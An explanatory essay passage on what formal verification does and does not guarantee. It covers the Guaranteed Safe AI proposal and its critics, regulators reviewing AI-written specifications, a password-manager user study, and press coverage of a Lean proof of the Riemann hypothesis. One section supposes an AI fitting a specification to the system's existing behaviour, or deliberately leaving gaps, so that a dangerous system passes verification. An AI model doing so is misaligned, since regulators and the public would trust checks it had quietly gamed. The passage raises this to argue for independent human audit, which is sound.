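In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified parts to the operating system, storage or network. Three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

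Gopinathan compares lean-zip to another such case, the C compiler CompCert. When researchers tested CompCert in 2011, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. In all these systems, the proofs worked well for the parts they covered. Verification is therefore a good reason to trust those parts, and testers should look for bugs in the unverified parts first.

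The developers of seL4, a small verified operating-system kernel, make that easier by publishing what their proofs assume. Their list includes these assumptions:

- The hardware works as its documentation describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- A small amount of low-level code, written by hand in assembly language, is correct.
- The code that starts the kernel has set it up properly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off or trustworthy.
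- For the proof that secrets stay secret, the model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers say that it doesn't include timing.

An engineer can compare each line of the list with a real machine. If the machine has a network card that writes directly to memory, someone needs to find out what restricts those writes. A similar list for lean-zip would have included the Lean runtime and the archive code, where both bugs were.

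### Proving that an AI system is safe

The claims so far concern programs and answers that an AI produced. A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system will itself behave safely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model predicts what would happen as a result of an action by the AI.
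- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that, according to the world model, the action meets the specification.

For an AI that manages an electricity grid, the specification might be that no power line carries more than its limit. The world model would predict the load on each line, allowing for uncertain demand and equipment failures. Before the AI could switch anything, the verifier would have to prove that the chance of an overload in the next hour was below one in a million. The AI would never control the grid directly, so nobody would need to understand how it reached its decisions.

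This partly avoids one objection that the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He points out that even a small AI model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. In the grid example, the verifier checks the AI's proposed actions instead of its parameters.

His second objection is harder to answer. He says of the proposal that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. A short calculation makes the same point:

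```
P(overload)  ≤  P(overload, if the model is right)  +  P(the model is wrong)
             ≤  0.000001  +  0.01
```

If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the best available bound on the probability of failure is about 1%, even if the verifier proved a much smaller one.

### Dickson's objections and the reply

Andrew Dickson develops this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, from August 2024. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool on the lander's software, but their proofs didn't cover the landing itself. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounted for about 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

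His other objections follow from the difficulty of modelling the world:

- The worst threats from AI involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model precisely. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
- Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the present state of the world, which nobody has.
- AI will help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications.
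- A buyer has no easy way to confirm that the machine in front of them, or the chatbot at the other end of a connection, is the one that the proof describes.

A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking more than anyone had proposed. Proving that any DNA sequence is harmless may be impossible, but proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain listed pathogens is a much narrower task. This is a fair point, but the narrower proof would support a much narrower claim.

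*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both critics. The co-author accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself, and that limit may be all the specification needs. The guarantee can also be a limit on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating, instead of a promise that nothing will go wrong.

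The reply also proposes monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, more cautious controller if measurements depart from the model's predictions. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic called this an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That isn't quite right, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring is a way to find out when it isn't. But the critic has a good case against the word "guaranteed", because most people who hear it won't think of a condition that needs constant checking.

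The reply's example about viruses shows how easily even a cautious model can leave something out. The reply suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people. This check is far more practical than simulating a whole human body, as Dickson had in mind. Yet a DNA sequence could also code for a poison, which harms people without infecting them, or for a virus that destroys crops. A regulator might therefore have a correct proof that a sequence "cannot infect a human" and still know too little about whether it is safe.

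The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Dickson supports verifying the software that runs power plants, and Hatfield-Dodds wants verification as one method among several. The reply says that the proposal suits areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. A company that called a general-purpose chatbot "guaranteed safe" would therefore be claiming more than the proposal's own defender supports.

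Since that exchange, AI has become far better at finding proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis showed. This makes the verifier's job easier, but Dickson had already expected that progress. Whether AI can write world models and specifications that people can rely on is still open, and Wang and colleagues' results are not encouraging even for short contest programs.

### When an AI also writes the specification

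In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests that artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell drugs without such bounds. Drug companies get their figures from trials on people, not from proofs, and a law that required only quantitative evidence about AI could likewise accept trials, tests and records of past failures. If the law required a proof, lawmakers would also have to decide who chooses the specification. Otherwise, companies could comply by proving something easy.

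Suppose a company asks a regulator to approve an AI that controls a city's water supply. It submits a machine-checked proof, with a specification and world model that an AI wrote. If the machine check is sound, the regulator can infer that the system has the specified formal property in that model. Without further evidence, it can't infer that the property covers water quality, or that the model allows for a broken sensor. The AI that wrote the specification may also have fitted it to whatever the system already did, as happened with the misled specifications, in which case even a dangerous system would pass.

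In the reply, the defender of guaranteed safe AI takes a similar position, expecting AI to help people write world models, suggest corrections and find counterexamples, but opposing full automation because an AI could make mistakes or deliberately leave gaps. De Moura adds that one company shouldn't supply both the AI and the verification, because that is a conflict of interest. An audit by another developer's AI would reduce that conflict, but in mathematics such an audit was enough only for reversible decisions, and poisoning a city's water can't be reversed.

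The regulator doesn't have to read Lean to improve on this. It can ask water engineers to list the accidents they fear before they see the specification, and then require the company to show which theorem rules out each one. It can ask the company to describe, in ordinary language, situations that the specification permits, and have the engineers look for dangerous ones. It can also require a list of assumptions like seL4's, with a named person responsible for each one and a plan in case it fails. If the company can't provide these, the proof may still show that the software is well made, but the regulator should ask for as much testing as it would without the proof.

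## Reporting a verified result without overstating it

Few people outside mathematics and software development know what formal verification is, so a journalist or press officer who uses the phrase can't predict how readers will understand it. Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, studied how ordinary users respond to it. Password managers are programs that create and store passwords.

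### What people hear

The researchers first interviewed 15 people. Ten of them tried a version of the password manager Bitwarden that explained what verification meant and showed a green icon beside the features that could be formally verified, such as the password generator and the vault where passwords are stored. The other five used the ordinary version.

When asked what the icon meant, five of the ten participants mentioned formal verification. The other five talked about security, saying for example that their passwords were safe. Three of the ten thought the whole product was verified, one of them because the icon had appeared in several places. The researchers had not verified anything in the prototype. Ten people recruited through the researchers' contacts are too few to show how common these misunderstandings are, but the misunderstandings arose even though everyone had received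 an explanation.

In the main study, the researchers surveyed 200 people online, with an average age of 26, about whether various features would make them more willing to use a password manager. One was being "mathematically correct", which they explained as having features "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". The survey never used the term "formal verification".

| Feature | Share who said it would make them more willing |
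|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a familiar, trustworthy company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| Has tutorials and other support | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69% |

The researchers invented the Password Manager Security Group to see whether people would approve of anything that sounded good, and about three quarters approved of its certificate. Most of the differences between pairs of features were not statistically significant, so the 10-point gap in approval between a mathematical proof and the invented certificate may be due to chance.

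When the researchers asked people why they valued mathematical correctness, 67 mentioned the mathematics itself. One wrote "because mathematics doesn't lie". More than half gave security as a reason. But whether a proof makes a password manager more secure depends on what the proof establishes.

In the same survey, 96% of respondents said they would stop using a password manager if their vault were exposed, but only 54.5% would stop if the generator ignored a request to include numbers. Yet the little earlier work on verifying password managers dealt with the generator. If a company verified only that part and advertised a "formally verified password manager", many customers would probably assume that the proof covered the vault.

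Carreira and colleagues advise developers to describe the specific consequences of verification in plain language, to find out which features matter most to users, and to avoid suggesting that verified software is automatically secure. The advice is good, but their own survey wording doesn't quite follow it. A feature is only "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof" if the specification includes everything users care about, and the hospital's access rule left some of that out.

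The study measured whether people like the idea of a verified product, not whether they realize that a correct proof can prove the wrong statement. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same announcement, telling only one group that nobody has compared the formal statement with the claim, and asking both how likely the claim is to be true.

### How the press covered the Riemann hypothesis

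Several news outlets explained this problem when Levent Alpöge announced his proof on November 20, 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Lean "cannot confirm that the claim is the famous problem", so reviewers would have to check the stated theorem. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that experts still had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly.

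They had their answer the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for accepting the proof:

1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Under the first, it says that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement.

Some outlets reported how the formal statement had been checked. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprinted the communities' announcement in English and Chinese, including who had vetted the statement. unwire.hk explained that the comparison with Mathlib ruled out an easier statement under the same name. The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* reported that the communities had checked the wording separately from the proof. On December 2, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann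 Hypothesis* (2026) reported who had certified the statement and that two tools had matched it to Mathlib's.

Other accounts emphasized the machine check. Mint quoted the communities as certifying "both the statement and the proof" but explained only the proof checkers, so readers who didn't already know the difference between the two could easily have missed it. A later Hindustan Times article opened by saying the organization behind Lean had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reported that two organizations had reviewed the code.

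These accounts were right about the Riemann hypothesis, but a reader could conclude from them that a theorem is true whenever Lean accepts the code, and then apply this rule to an announcement where nobody has checked the formal statement.

The two articles from November 20 explained the risk more clearly than some published after experts had dealt with it. This is understandable, since a settled question may look like a technical detail rather than news. But a few articles about one very famous theorem can't show how reporters usually handle verified results.

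The December article also used "formal verification" in two senses. It reported that Lean had formally verified the proof, and then that the Clay Mathematics Institute would award a prize only after "formal verification is complete", but the institute's rules require publication and general acceptance by mathematicians. Reporters can avoid this confusion by using "formally verified" only for machine checks and calling the institute's decision "official recognition".

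A machine check doesn't cover the other facts in an announcement either. The Hindustan Times and Mint repeated Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages of material produced with AI. International Business Times later reported that he had apologized for a joke about that figure.

### What a Palomar listing means

A reporter may have no paper to consult when a result is announced. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that mathematicians had begun using a Lean check as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, held back a result because Lean hadn't verified it yet.

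In such cases, outsiders can look at Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs. Terence Tao announced it in August 2026 in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, where he explained that people who don't know Lean have trouble telling whether a collection of code proves what its authors claim.

Palomar's template for submissions shows how the process works:

1. The authors put the formal statement in a short file called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The file should be readable and should explain its definitions. It can draw on Lean itself, Mathlib and two other libraries, Tau Ceti and CSLib, but Palomar prominently flags any use of the last two because they give readers more to trust.
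2. The proof goes in a separate file, which may use other code.
3. A disclosure file records who did the work, how they used automation, how faithful the statement is to its source, and who has reviewed it. The authors also have to say how each source relates to the result, for example whether they formalized its proof or found a different one.
4. Comparator, with nanoda switched on, checks that the proof proves the statement in the challenge file.
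5. The authors submit one exact snapshot of the code, and Palomar decides whether it meets an editorial minimum. The template's own example theorem passes the mechanical check but is too trivial to meet this minimum.

The disclosure file's template has a sensible safeguard against flattering defaults. Its entries for automation and review status are deliberately invalid, so authors have to fill them in.

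Here is how the payments company's useless theorem would look in this format:

```
-- Challenge.lean, for people to read
theorem never_below_zero (balance spent : Nat) :
    balance - spent ≥ 0 := sorry

-- Solution.lean, for machines to check
theorem never_below_zero (balance spent : Nat) :
    balance - spent ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Comparator would accept it. Palomar's editors would probably reject it as trivial, but they might miss a subtler mistake in the statement of a hard theorem. The format would still help, because a specialist could find the mistake in the challenge file without reading the proof. Someone on the forum where Weng had asked about subtraction recommended separate challenge files for a similar reason, as "a clear target" for the proof.

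Palomar warns that passing the mechanical check doesn't establish that the statement is faithful to its source, or that the result is new, important or peer-reviewed. The authors supply the entries about faithfulness and review, so a reporter should attribute those claims to them and contact any named reviewer.

"Certified by Palomar" would therefore be the wrong description. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Tao calls the registry roughly "the analogue of a preprint server for Lean proofs". A preprint server is a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Science journalists already know to ask a specialist who wasn't involved about a preprint. With a Palomar listing, they can send that specialist the challenge file and ask whether it matches the headline's claim.

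### What authors should have to disclose

Mathematicians have also proposed rules for authors who use AI. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) describes the Leiden Declaration, a widely endorsed set of norms from June 2026. Under these norms, authors should disclose any use of AI, look for earlier work that the AI failed to cite, and provide a formalization where feasible and appropriate. The human authors remain fully responsible for the correctness of what they publish.

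Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, thinks these norms leave out too much. His August 2026 proposal would require authors who report an AI's result to do three further things:

- provide a formalization that a machine can check
- publish the prompts, the exact version of the AI and any software that guided it
- write an explanation that helps people understand the result

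He wouldn't require code that meets Mathlib's standards, because few authors have the specialized knowledge to write it.

Boldt expects authors to object that other mathematicians don't face such demands. He replies that authors who use AI do much less work, and that journals need protection from a flood of quickly produced papers. The second point is stronger, because the evidence a result needs should depend on how likely it is to be wrong and how hard it is to check, and an author's effort is a poor guide to either. Boldt's better argument, made elsewhere in his paper, is that AI-written proofs often contain subtle mistakes.

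A universal rule would also be impractical in some fields, where stating the theorem in Lean is a large project in itself. Even the AnnalsChallenge team formalized none of its hardest papers. In other cases a formalization adds little. The AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge posted on social media in July, is short enough to check by direct calculation. The Leiden Declaration's phrase "feasible and appropriate" suits both cases better, although it also gives authors an easy excuse not to formalize.

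If a rule required authors to formalize their results but not to audit the formal statements, they would publish many more AI-written statements that nobody has read, and could call them all "formally verified" with some justification. Boldt accepts that a formalization may not match the informal result. The rule would be safer if authors also had to name the person who compared the two, or state that nobody had.

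The Riemann hypothesis raises a problem for the norm about responsibility. Boldt thinks authors can't take full responsibility for a result unless they understand every argument in it. Alpöge published no human-readable proof, and acknowledged that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". By Boldt's standard he should have waited, perhaps for years. Because he didn't, other people could start explaining the proof, and by November 22 the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had published a draft guide to its methods, as unwire.hk reports. It seems more workable to hold authors responsible for the formal statement, which they can understand even when they can't follow the proof.

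Publishing prompts would also help outsiders judge the statement, because a prompt can show whether people gave the AI a fixed statement to prove or let it write its own. Boldt praises OpenAI for releasing the full two-page prompt behind its July proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, although the company didn't reveal which version of its model it used.

### A form of words

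In a February 2026 post copied on Hackers' Pub, Tao wrote that a Lean formalization can provide extremely high confidence in a proof "when used correctly". Readers can't tell whether people used Lean correctly unless the report includes some details. This form of words has room for the main ones:

> [Who] has proved that [the claim, as the theorem states it]. [Who] wrote the formal statement, [before or after] the proof was found. [Who] compared it with [the original claim] and found [what]. [Which programs] accepted the proof, and [who] ran them. The result still depends on [what remains assumed].

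The first sentence should include any condition that changes the meaning, such as the outside force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem. If nobody has audited the statement, the third sentence should be "Nobody has yet compared the formal statement with the original claim." If the company won't answer, the report can say that instead.

Business Today's account of the Riemann hypothesis proof is a good one to rewrite. It reported that the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative had "independently reviewed the code" and were confident in the proof. This suggests two separate reviews, but the organizations had endorsed a single joint announcement. It also suggests that people had read the code, which at 17 million lines nobody could have done in a day. In the form above, the report might read:

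> Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The formal statement, which people wrote more than a year before the proof, comes from Mathlib, a public library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two comparison tools confirmed that the statement Alpöge proved matches it exactly. Several independently written programs accepted the proof, and dozens of people rebuilt the code. No person has read the whole proof. The result still depends on Mathlib's definitions, the standard axioms of mathematics, and the programs and computers that checked it.

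A reporter can credit the statement to Loeffler and Stoll, whose project added it to Mathlib. The last sentence mentions axioms because even the formal proofs that two of the checkers are reliable assume set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

The rewritten version is more cautious than Business Today's, but it gives readers better reasons to believe the result. A reporter with room for two sentences could write: "A mathematician working with AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted the formal statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof."

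For a product, the first sentence should name the part that the proof covers, and the last should name any important part that it doesn't. A password manager with a verified generator could be advertised like this:

> We have proved that our password generator always follows the length and character rules you choose. The proof does not cover the vault that stores your passwords.

The payments company would have to write that an AI wrote both the formal statement and the proof, and that nobody had compared the statement with the company's promise to customers. To avoid publishing that, the company would probably prefer to pay a specialist to read one line of Lean.
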